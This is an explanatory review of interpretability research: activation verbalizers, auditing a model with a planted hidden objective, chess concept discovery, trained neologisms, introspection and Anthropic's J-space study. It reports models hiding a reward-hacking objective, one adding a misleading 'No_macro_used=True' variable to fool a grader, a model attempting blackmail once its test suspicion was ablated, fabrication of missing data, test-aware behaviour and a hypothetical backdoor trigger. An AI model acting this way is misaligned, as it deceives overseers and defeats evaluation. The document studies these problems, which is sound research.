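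To measure this more systematically, they took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if at least one description did. The judge agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model takes a situation to be a test. The researchers therefore made three changes that should raise or lower the measure if it works:

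- They compared tests with real use. The measure was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. It was 4% on coding sessions by Anthropic staff, where both positive cases were conversations about designing evaluations.
- They steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested. On all six evaluations in the main comparison, the measure rose or fell as expected.
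- They rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. On all eleven evaluations the measure fell or stayed the same, though several differences were within the noise.

Anthropic reports figures of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified (a set of programming problems), and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

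The verbalizer's own knowledge is a serious complication. Some descriptions name the benchmark, but a verbalizer that recovered part of a well-known question could identify it even if the target had not. Neither the comparison with real use nor the realistic prompts rule this out, because both change the text. Steering is better evidence because it changes the target's activations directly. But it adds a strong signal about testing to the activations the verbalizer reads, so it shows that the verbalizer can detect such a signal but doesn't show how often one occurs naturally.

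The percentages are useful only for comparing conditions. They depend on an arbitrary rule, which counts a transcript as aware if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test. If each description had an independent 0.5% chance of mentioning one, 22% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 descriptions and 63% with 200. The percentages can also be too low, as on the blackmail test, where the model wrote that it suspected a test in a larger share of transcripts than the measure counted as aware. The responses were several thousand tokens long, and the 50 described tokens mostly missed the relevant sentence. Even descriptions of tokens next to that sentence didn't mention a test.

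Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test would take less effort, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model could draw new conclusions from the whole conversation or answer dishonestly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) instead questions an activation oracle about a model built to study this behaviour. The paper asks the oracle whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeats the question with the options reversed, because an oracle may favour the last option.

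### Auditing a model with a planted objective

An auditing test measures whether descriptions help someone find a problem they don't already know about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Its training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the language model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

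The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use a verbalizer, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits, which is that the model has learned that they exploit errors in reward models. Reporting a habit, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, did not count as success.

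| Training data the auditor could search | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 12% to 15% success with a verbalizer, under 3% without one |
| The initial training text only | Search worked well alone; the verbalizer brought no benefit |
| All stages of training | Less success than with the initial text only; the verbalizer helped |

Access to training data can turn the audit into a search for incriminating documents. When the auditor could search only the initial training text, it often typed "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. When it could search all the training data, it mostly searched the later stages, where it expected to find the cause. In earlier experiments, a sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training data included the fictional documents. Anthropic points out that in a real case the relevant data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might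 be responsible.

In a typical successful audit without training data, the auditor got the model to write a recipe with chocolate, then read the descriptions of the model's activations. Some descriptions referred to "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none that connected them.

A success rate of 12% to 15% is a clear improvement over 3%, but most audits still failed. With ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 75%, but someone would have to recognise which of the ten reports was right. The verbalizer also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found.

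The result depended on the choice of layer. The successful verbalizer read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier researchers had located a feature for reward-model bias. Verbalizers that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not their cause. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

The problem that Li and colleagues identified also applies to this result. The verbalizer's training data did not include the fictional study, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, which had learned about it. A description that mentions reward-model bias may therefore draw on the verbalizer's existing knowledge as well as on the activation. An auditor might not mind, since that knowledge came from the audited model, but this possibility weakens the claim that the bias was present in the activation while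 the model wrote the recipe.

### Tests beyond one planted objective

One model with one hidden objective is a narrow basis for judging a method. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, and an agent that can use different sets of tools to audit them. The models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were the easiest to audit, and most tools, including interpretability tools, helped with them. The model with the fictional Oxford study also learned partly from synthetic documents, so it may be easier to audit than a model whose fault arose in some other way.

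Bazzani and Mossing built tests in which they could establish the cause of a model's answer. They gave Qwen3 8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If the model chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, the mark had misled it. If it gave the same wrong answer both times, the mark had not caused the error. A language model then tried to tell the two cases apart from a description of the activation at the last mark. Its performance stopped improving early in the autoencoder's training, and none of the changes to the method that helped elsewhere improved it.

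In another test, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and the researchers kept the cases where Qwen made up the missing information without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passage suggested it was made up, using phrases such as "mock license records". About 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts falsely suggested the same. Results varied too much between training runs for Bazzani and Mossing to compare versions of the verbalizer on this test.

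The broadest test so far used faults that nobody had planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent look for unexpected behaviour in models' answers to real prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested the wrong range. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 answers.

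The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction task. A second agent read the transcript and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 or less. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. For both target models, none of these tools improved predictions over reading the transcript alone. The result was the same with agents from three developers, and after an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings. Several of the researchers had also worked on the autoencoder study, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain the result.

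The agents used the tools, and the output sometimes helped, for instance by revealing an association the model had memorised. But it misled them or missed the relevant information often enough to cancel the gain. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. They explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt, in which case a more accurate verbalizer would not help with this task.

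## Finding concepts people do not yet have

All the methods described so far either start from a concept that people have named or end in existing words. A probe needs labelled examples, the Jacobian lens can show only single tokens, and verbalizers write ordinary sentences. If a network uses a concept that people have no word for, these methods will either miss it or give it the name of something similar.

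A wrong name can be harder to notice than a missing one. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found in a language network. Its activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, so the label is reasonable, but it encourages people to assume that the neuron responds to exactly what they mean by sentiment.

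Board games are a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts, because programs play them better than any person. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised commentators with a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo won the game, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim write that people still don't understand the general idea behind the move.

### Concept vectors from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Much of what it learned is familiar to human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations.

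Another chess network gives more reason to expect unfamiliar concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They conclude that the deeper layers drift away from human concepts. But those layers may instead hold familiar concepts in a form the test doesn't detect well, as the Othello network suggests.

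In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to people. They published a journal version in 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Their concepts are directions in activation space, like the concept activation vectors used in probing, but they find these directions without labels.

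The method relies on AlphaZero's own preferences. From a given position, the search explores the line of play it considers best and several worse ones. If AlphaZero prefers the best line because it increases some property, the activations along that line should score higher on the direction for the property. Let a_t be the activation after t moves of the best line and b_t the activation after t moves of a worse one. The researchers look for the vector v that minimises

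|v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to v · a_t ≥ v · b_t for every t up to T.

Minimising the sum favours vectors with few non-zero entries. The conditions as written also allow a vector of zeros, so a working version must exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum difference.

Suppose the activations are (3, 1) and (4, 1) along the best line, and (1, 1) and (2, 3) along the worse one. With the vector (1, 0), the best line scores 3 and 4 and the worse line scores 1 and 2, so the vector meets both conditions. The vector (0, 1) fails on the second move, where the best line scores 1 and the worse line scores 3.

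For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, because its choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add worse lines that branch off later, which puts more constraints on v and makes an accidental fit less likely.

They chose positions and layers where new concepts seemed most likely. They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, of slightly different strength, disagreed on the best move. To choose the layers, they counted how many independent directions the activations span in AlphaZero's games and in grandmasters' games. The count was higher for AlphaZero's games in layer 19 (8,269 versus 7,857) and layer 23 (6,771 versus 6,544), so they searched those two layers.

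### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Many vectors found this way represent a known concept or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could help another player, starting with an AI student. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others.

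Any lesson from a stronger player might help a student, so the control was a second student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student trained on the concept learned faster than the control. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The next filter measured novelty. The researchers rebuilt each vector from a fixed number of directions taken from AlphaZero's games, then from the same number taken from human games, and calculated

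novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions.

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

"New" here means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, so the score could count an idea as new even if strong players know it but rarely get to use it.

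### Teaching grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

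| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work when it would otherwise lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from 0 to 2 correct answers out of 4.

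All four players improved, but the test is too small to show much. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But given the numbers of rises and falls, the standard error must be at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

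A larger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group of players who studied other AlphaZero positions, although they used that comparison for the AI student. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves. They acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level look for such moves anyway. The new puzzles may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

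Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, what they learned is hard to put into words. The researchers describe the bishop concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, but warn that this may be incomplete. They also measured how it relates to named concepts, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term.

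### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose creating such terms through training. They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and use it in ordinary prompts. Training adjusts only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input, until the model is more likely to give one set of responses than another. The other weights stay fixed, so the model's behaviour is unchanged on prompts that don't contain the word.

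In one example, researchers trained a new word to mean the kind of response that Google's Gemma model rates highly. Gemma wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones.

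The gap is modest, partly because Gemma gives most responses a 4. Training never included a negative request, but the new word still combined sensibly with "not". When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused to provide unsafe recipes, and refusals were often among the responses it scored lowest. The researchers also learned something about Gemma's preferences from this.

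Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that a single word for a new concept is worth having because people can reuse it and combine it with other words, for instance by asking for answers that are good in Gemma's sense but short. They accept that a longer description in existing language may be possible for any concept.

### Control without understanding

A more serious objection is that someone can use a word to control a model without knowing what the word means. The three researchers concede that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. A follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), examined whether the model could explain its new words.

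They trained words for seven simple concepts on Gemma 3 4B, then asked it for synonyms and put 12 open questions to it about each word. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarised Gemma's answers as an instruction. To check a synonym or an instruction, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured

share of the gap closed = (result − usual behaviour) / (training examples − usual behaviour).

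Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the "single sentence" word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed 65% of the gap to the 1.2-sentence average of the word's training examples. The same request cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people wouldn't associate it with brevity.

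The main results include these:

| Intended effect | New word | Summarised description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words and the longer descriptions usually worked well, but the synonyms were poor. The first synonym for the "like" word was "solitary", and others included "lone" and "isolated". These probably appeared because the researchers had initialised that embedding with the word "single", and Gemma may have been describing what was left of it.

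A description can also score well on the substitution test without being a good explanation. The description for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. This produces wrong answers, which may be why the description scored above 100%, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that the word means "wrong". The test therefore measures something closer to fidelity than to faithfulness.

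Machine-only synonyms raise a similar worry about verbalizers, whose descriptions could rely on words that the model uses differently than people do. Tests on natural language autoencoders are evidence against this, because paraphrasing or translating the descriptions preserved most of the reconstruction.

### Whether everything can be put into words

An attempt to describe an activation in words that a person could understand and use might fail because no existing word fits, no short description exists, or the model has no access to the information. Someone could always read out the activation's numbers, but that puts it into words only in a trivial sense.

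A missing word is the easiest to deal with. People can use a phrase, learn from examples as the grandmasters did, or agree on a new term.

Some concepts may have no short description. If a feature responds to 1,000 unrelated names, the shortest accurate description may be the whole list. Hewitt and colleagues tested a related difficulty by training a word to stand for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to the model's usual ones. That definition identifies the concept but doesn't explain how to write such an answer. The model produced one 28% of the time when its prompt included five examples, and 67% of the time when it included the trained word. The concept was therefore hard to convey with a few examples, though a short instruction might still have worked.

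Natural language autoencoders don't settle the matter either. Their descriptions leave 20% to 40% of the variance in Claude's activations unexplained, but imperfect training or the length limit could be the cause. If reconstruction kept improving as longer descriptions were allowed, the limit would be at least part of the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that where training barely improved a test score, the information might be hard for even a perfect verbalizer to express, but it might also be absent from the activation, or the test might be noisy.

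The model may also lack access to information that a person could easily put into words. Suppose someone trains a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains "kestrel-7". The model might be unable to name this trigger when asked, because it learned to respond to the string but not to recall it. An auditor could still find the trigger by testing many strings, or by finding a feature that is active only when the code is insecure. A verbalizer might miss the trigger on a prompt without the string, because the link between the string and insecure code is stored in the weights and may not show in the activations until the string appears.

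The "like" experiment comes close to testing this. Anyone could describe the concept as "uses the word 'like' very often", and Gemma followed it reliably, but the description based on its answers closed only 32% of the gap. Even this may overstate what Gemma could report, because Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based the description on how often "like" appeared in Gemma's answers. Bazzani and Mossing's test of guessing an author's age suggests a similar lack of access.

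A model that doesn't mention something may still be able to state it. In a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the model had instructions not to use macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". Its output didn't explain why, but a verbalizer's descriptions suggested it meant the variable to mislead a grader. The transcript alone can't show whether the model could have said so if asked.

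## What a model can report about its own internal states

Probes, lenses and verbalizers read a model's activations from outside. A model can also describe its own processing when asked, but that description is text output like any other. It may be accurate, or it may just be the usual answer to such a question, and the wording doesn't show which.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that a Claude model incorrectly described how it adds. The model uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that finds its last digit. For 36 + 59, it combines an estimate in the low nineties with a last digit of 5 to get 95. But when someone asked how it got its answer, it described carrying the one, the method children learn at school. The model probably learned that explanation from written accounts of arithmetic and developed its own method separately.

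In their commentary on Anthropic's J-space study, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that people also invent explanations of their own mental processes. To find out whether a report depends on an internal state, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the report changes.

### Planting a concept

Jack Lindsey introduced a test of this kind in 2025, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it:

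1. Find a vector that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters.
2. Tell the model that someone may have planted a "thought" in its activations, and ask whether it notices one and what it is about.
3. Add the vector to the residual stream on some trials and leave the others alone.
4. Compare the model's answers on the two sets of trials.

Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected a planted concept and named it correctly, as did some other models at lower rates. Opus 4.1 reported noticing a planted concept at the very start of its reply, before the vector used to plant it had affected any text from which the model could have inferred the concept. The paper warns that the rest of the reply may still be confabulated.

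The trials without a planted concept are essential for comparison. A model that reports noticing a thought on 40% of the planted trials is impressive if it never does so on the others, but a 40% rate on both gives no evidence that the model detects the planted concept.

Even a model with no false alarms might not be examining its own state. Adding a "lightning" vector makes the word "lightning" more likely, so a model that has to name a thought may say "lightning" for that reason alone. The vector could also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts an argument that making a word more likely explains how a model names a planted concept better than how it notices one, because a "lightning" vector has no direct connection to the idea that someone has planted something.

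*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a stricter version of the test on the open model Qwen-32B. The researchers steered the model only while it processed the first turn of the conversation and stopped before it answered, so the vector could influence the answer only through what the model had stored about that turn. They also examined the probabilities of possible answers, which can reveal a signal too weak to change what the model writes. They found such signals in Qwen-32B and two larger models. In all three, the signal weakened in the final layers, so a model's written answers may understate what its earlier layers encode.

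### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Other researchers have reproduced the basic result. Vogel did so in 2025 with another open Qwen model, after finding a suitable prompt. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test on open models with extra controls for a bias towards "yes", including a bias specific to this kind of question. The results depended heavily on the prompt, but the controls could not explain all of the detection. The controls are not easy to interpret, and Lederman and Mahowald changed their reading of one after deciding that their analysis in an earlier version of the paper had been incomplete.

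The main finding is that the models could often tell that something unusual had happened but not which concept had been planted. Their wrong guesses tended to be common words. Detecting a planted concept and identifying it therefore seem to be separate abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also cites evidence that successive layers rotate planted vectors towards a shared direction that signals detection. This would explain how a model can notice a planted concept without being able to identify it.

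Lederman and Mahowald also investigated whether the model might be reacting to the text instead of its own state. Steering a model towards "lightning" makes it assign a higher probability to text about lightning and a lower probability to other text. An ordinary question about planted thoughts would then be slightly less probable than usual, and the model could report an anomaly for that reason.

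*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect planted concepts accurately, but questions whether this is self-knowledge. The model might represent the fact that something has altered its activations, or it might respond to an irregularity as it would to a misprint and call it a planted thought because the prompt offers that description.

A study that *Latent Introspection* cites supports the second explanation. The study reproduced the detection result, but its models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to the input text. If the models were identifying changes to their activations, they should have been able to tell the two apart.

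### Training models to describe themselves

Training can make self-reports much more accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites work by Rivera and Africa, who trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect steering. The model detected 95.5% of cases, with no false alarms. Plunkett and colleagues gave models new preferences through training, then trained them further to describe those preferences more accurately. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour.

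The paper objects that such studies show what kinds of self-report a model can learn through training, not whether models have a general ability to introspect without it. Training may teach the model a mechanism that works only for the trained task. For example, a model rewarded for noticing steering could learn to detect activation vectors of unusual length.

A model's accurate description of its own preference can also come from ordinary inference. Suppose a model learns to weight price three times as heavily as size when choosing a flat, and then describes this weighting correctly. Another model could infer the same weighting from a list of the first model's choices. To show privileged access to its internal states, the first model would have to describe itself more accurately than an observer with the same evidence about its behaviour.

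### Where the reported concept comes from

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested which part of an activation determines what Claude reports. Their candidate was the J-space, which consists of a few lens vectors, each standing for a word the model is disposed to say.

In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category and then name it. When the category was sports, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. Swapping the lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" changed the model's answer to rugby. The researchers repeated this for 14 categories, using only replacements that were not already among the model's ten most likely answers. After the swap, the replacement was among the five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

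This is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers chose these vectors for their effect on the model's words. They therefore tested whether other parts of the model's representation of a concept would work as well. To get a concept vector for rugby, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the vector in two:

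concept vector = J-space part + everything else.

The J-space part, a sum of up to 16 lens vectors, typically held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped it, the replacement appeared in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. That 5% disappeared when they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values in every layer, which prevented the model from rebuilding the concept there.

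The researchers rescaled all these changes to the same size, which affects how the 59% should be interpreted. The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance, so it has only about a quarter of the vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25). Rescaling therefore enlarges it nearly four times as much as the rest. The result shows that the J-space part has the more effective direction, but not how much of the model's normal report comes from it.

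A second experiment makes the size difference less of a concern. The researchers asked Lindsey's question about planted thoughts, but wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, including a claim that it had detected one. When they planted nothing, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had also shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question, which suggested that the model was reporting whatever its J-space had contained then.

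They then inserted single lens vectors while the model read the question, and in most trials it named the inserted concept. The "lightning" vector made the model say "lightning" at the point in the reply that called for the concept, but not earlier. The J-space part of a concept vector worked nearly as well as a lens vector, while the rest of the concept vector produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

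The researchers also identified attention heads that pass J-space content from one position to another. Ablating the top 1% of these heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Ablating the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

This is good evidence about where the named concept comes from. It doesn't settle the dispute about whether the model notices anything, because the researchers had already written the claim of detection into the reply. The "elephant" answer also shows that a model can wrongly report a word from its own processing as planted by someone else.

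### Holding a concept in mind

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude could bring a thought to mind on request, as people can. They told it to copy a sentence about a painting while silently calculating 3² − 2, and to copy the same sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the citrus test, "orange" was at the top of the lens's list partway through the sentence, and "thinking" and "imagery" appeared at other layers.

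Over many trials, the target almost never appeared when the prompt gave no instruction about it. It appeared in a substantial share of trials when the model was told to think about it, and more often in larger models. When the model was told to ignore it, the target appeared less often but still more than with no instruction, much as people who try not to think of a white bear have trouble keeping it out of mind.

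A bare mention worked almost as well, so the model's control is limited. Nanda's group had moderate success in reproducing the effect on Qwen.

### Steps the model doesn't write down

Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the number of legs in Claude's answer from 8 to 6, which suggested that Claude also reasons with J-space content. Gurnee and colleagues repeated such swaps on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

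In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept (such as "spider") took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer (such as "8"), as expected if the model uses the intermediate concept to work out the answer. Under a simpler explanation, the "spider" vector contains a little of "8", so swapping it changes the answer directly, and both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

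The researchers also found the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that implied the same concept. They split these vectors as before and tested them on 90 questions:

| Part of the vector swapped | Answer changes to fit the replacement |
|---|---|
| J-space part, about 10% to 15% of the variance | 61% |
| Everything else | 28% |
| Everything else, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

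The lens vectors themselves scored 60%. The rest of the activation contributes more here than it does to reports (28% versus 5%), although most of its effect still passes through the J-space.

Nanda considered whether a model might instead represent Paris as "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, in which case it would not need to identify the country first. Swapping the country should then work about as well as swapping the capital, but on Claude, swapping the country worked considerably better in the layers between the two steps. His replication on Qwen did not show this advantage, so the evidence for a separate intermediate step comes mainly from Claude.

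J-space content can also affect a plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude was going to end the next line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "the morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned rhyme influenced earlier words.

If many processes use the same representation, replacing it should change the answers to many questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China". Claude then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency.

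Over 192 trials with countries, animals, months and number words, the swap produced the expected answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked particularly well for countries and least well for number words. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps usually failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle those concepts elsewhere, or the lens may represent them poorly.

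When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42 and finally 49 at increasing depth. This shows the intermediate results but not how the model computed each one. A model could therefore correctly report 21 as an intermediate result and still be wrong about how it added 4 and 17. Dehaene and Naccache cite the addition study and suspect that the J-space has a gap of this kind, but they say the evidence is still insufficient.

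### Using information without reporting it

The experiments on verb tense showed that a model can use a property without putting the property's name in the J-space. Parts of speech work the same way. Claude completed a sentence with the adjective "unacceptable" while the lens did not show the word "adjective". When Claude was asked what part of speech would come next, the lens showed adjective-related words at three positions in the same passage.

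Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether tasks that need the same information all take it from the J-space. For the Spanish passages, they swapped "Spanish" with "French". For another set of passages, whose lines were all about the same width, they replaced any number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties.

| Task | Does the lens show the property? | Does the swap change the answer? |
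|---|---|---|
| Continue a Spanish passage | Yes | No |
| Say whether a passage switches language | Yes | No |
| Name the language | Yes | Yes |
| Name an author, greeting or currency that goes with the language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue a text with lines of a fixed width | No | No |
| State the number of characters in a line | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | Yes |

For one passage, Claude gave the line width as 46 before the swap and 65 after it. When it had to give only the first letter of the number, its answer changed from F to S. But when it continued the text, it broke the lines in the same place before and after the swap, so it was evidently tracking the width in some other form.

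The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all the language tasks, even those where changing it made no difference. A word's appearance in the J-space therefore doesn't show that the model is using it for its current task, though the model may be able to report it. Both experiments were small, and the one on line width used only 11 passages.

### Removing the J-space

To see what the model can do without its J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was already likely to output next, so that the test would target its reasoning rather than its word choice.

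After the ablation, Sonnet 4.5 remained fluent and could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero under the strongest version of the ablation. On summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets, it did worse than the smaller, unablated Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it then had less to keep track of internally.

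Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible and automatic processing, but they have no way to predict which side a new task will fall on. Performance on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, also fell sharply, although they count simple factual recall as automatic. They suggest one could define automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks can do without it would be true by definition and no longer a discovery.

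Removing J-space content while Claude described its stream of consciousness made its language more mechanical and detached. Changes of the same size in other directions had little effect. But the removal had the same effect when Claude described how a person might feel while waiting for dreaded news. The J-space therefore seems to support language about experience in general, and this result is not evidence that Claude's descriptions of itself report anything it experiences.

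The J-space can also contain an assessment that the model acts on but does not always state. In the blackmail test, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as Sonnet 4.5 read the prompt. The researchers ablated the vectors for these and similar words and ran the test 180 times. The model wrote that it suspected a test in 3% of runs, down from 71% before the ablation, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, up from none.

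Nanda is cautious about this result because the ablation also makes the model less likely to write words such as "fake". A model that doesn't write down its suspicion may behave differently for that reason alone. He still expects the suspicion itself to have some effect, since the original model never attempted blackmail even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

### Comparison with the human brain

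The J-space study takes its terms from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. According to the theory, specialised processes do most of the brain's work, in parallel and without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, where many of these processes can use it. People can then report it, reason with it and use it for new purposes.

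Dehaene and Naccache see strong parallels between this workspace and the J-space, and call the study a landmark. Anthropic invited their commentary before publication, and the exchange led to new experiments. They pointed out, for instance, that the draft did not demonstrate ignition, a sudden, widespread response in the brain. A stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends either to trigger this response or to fade, with little in between.

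Gurnee and colleagues tested for something similar by blending the input embeddings of two countries, e_A and e_B:

input = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A.

As α rose from 0 to 1, the activations in early layers moved gradually from one country to the other. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Both the full activation and its J-space part showed this pattern, though the switch became sharp slightly earlier in the J-space. The result therefore supports a parallel with the brain but does not show that the J-space causes the switch.

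Another suggested experiment tested whether the model can avoid an obvious answer. Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early J-space layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say France when it was supposed to name another country. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how the prefrontal cortex suppresses a habitual response.

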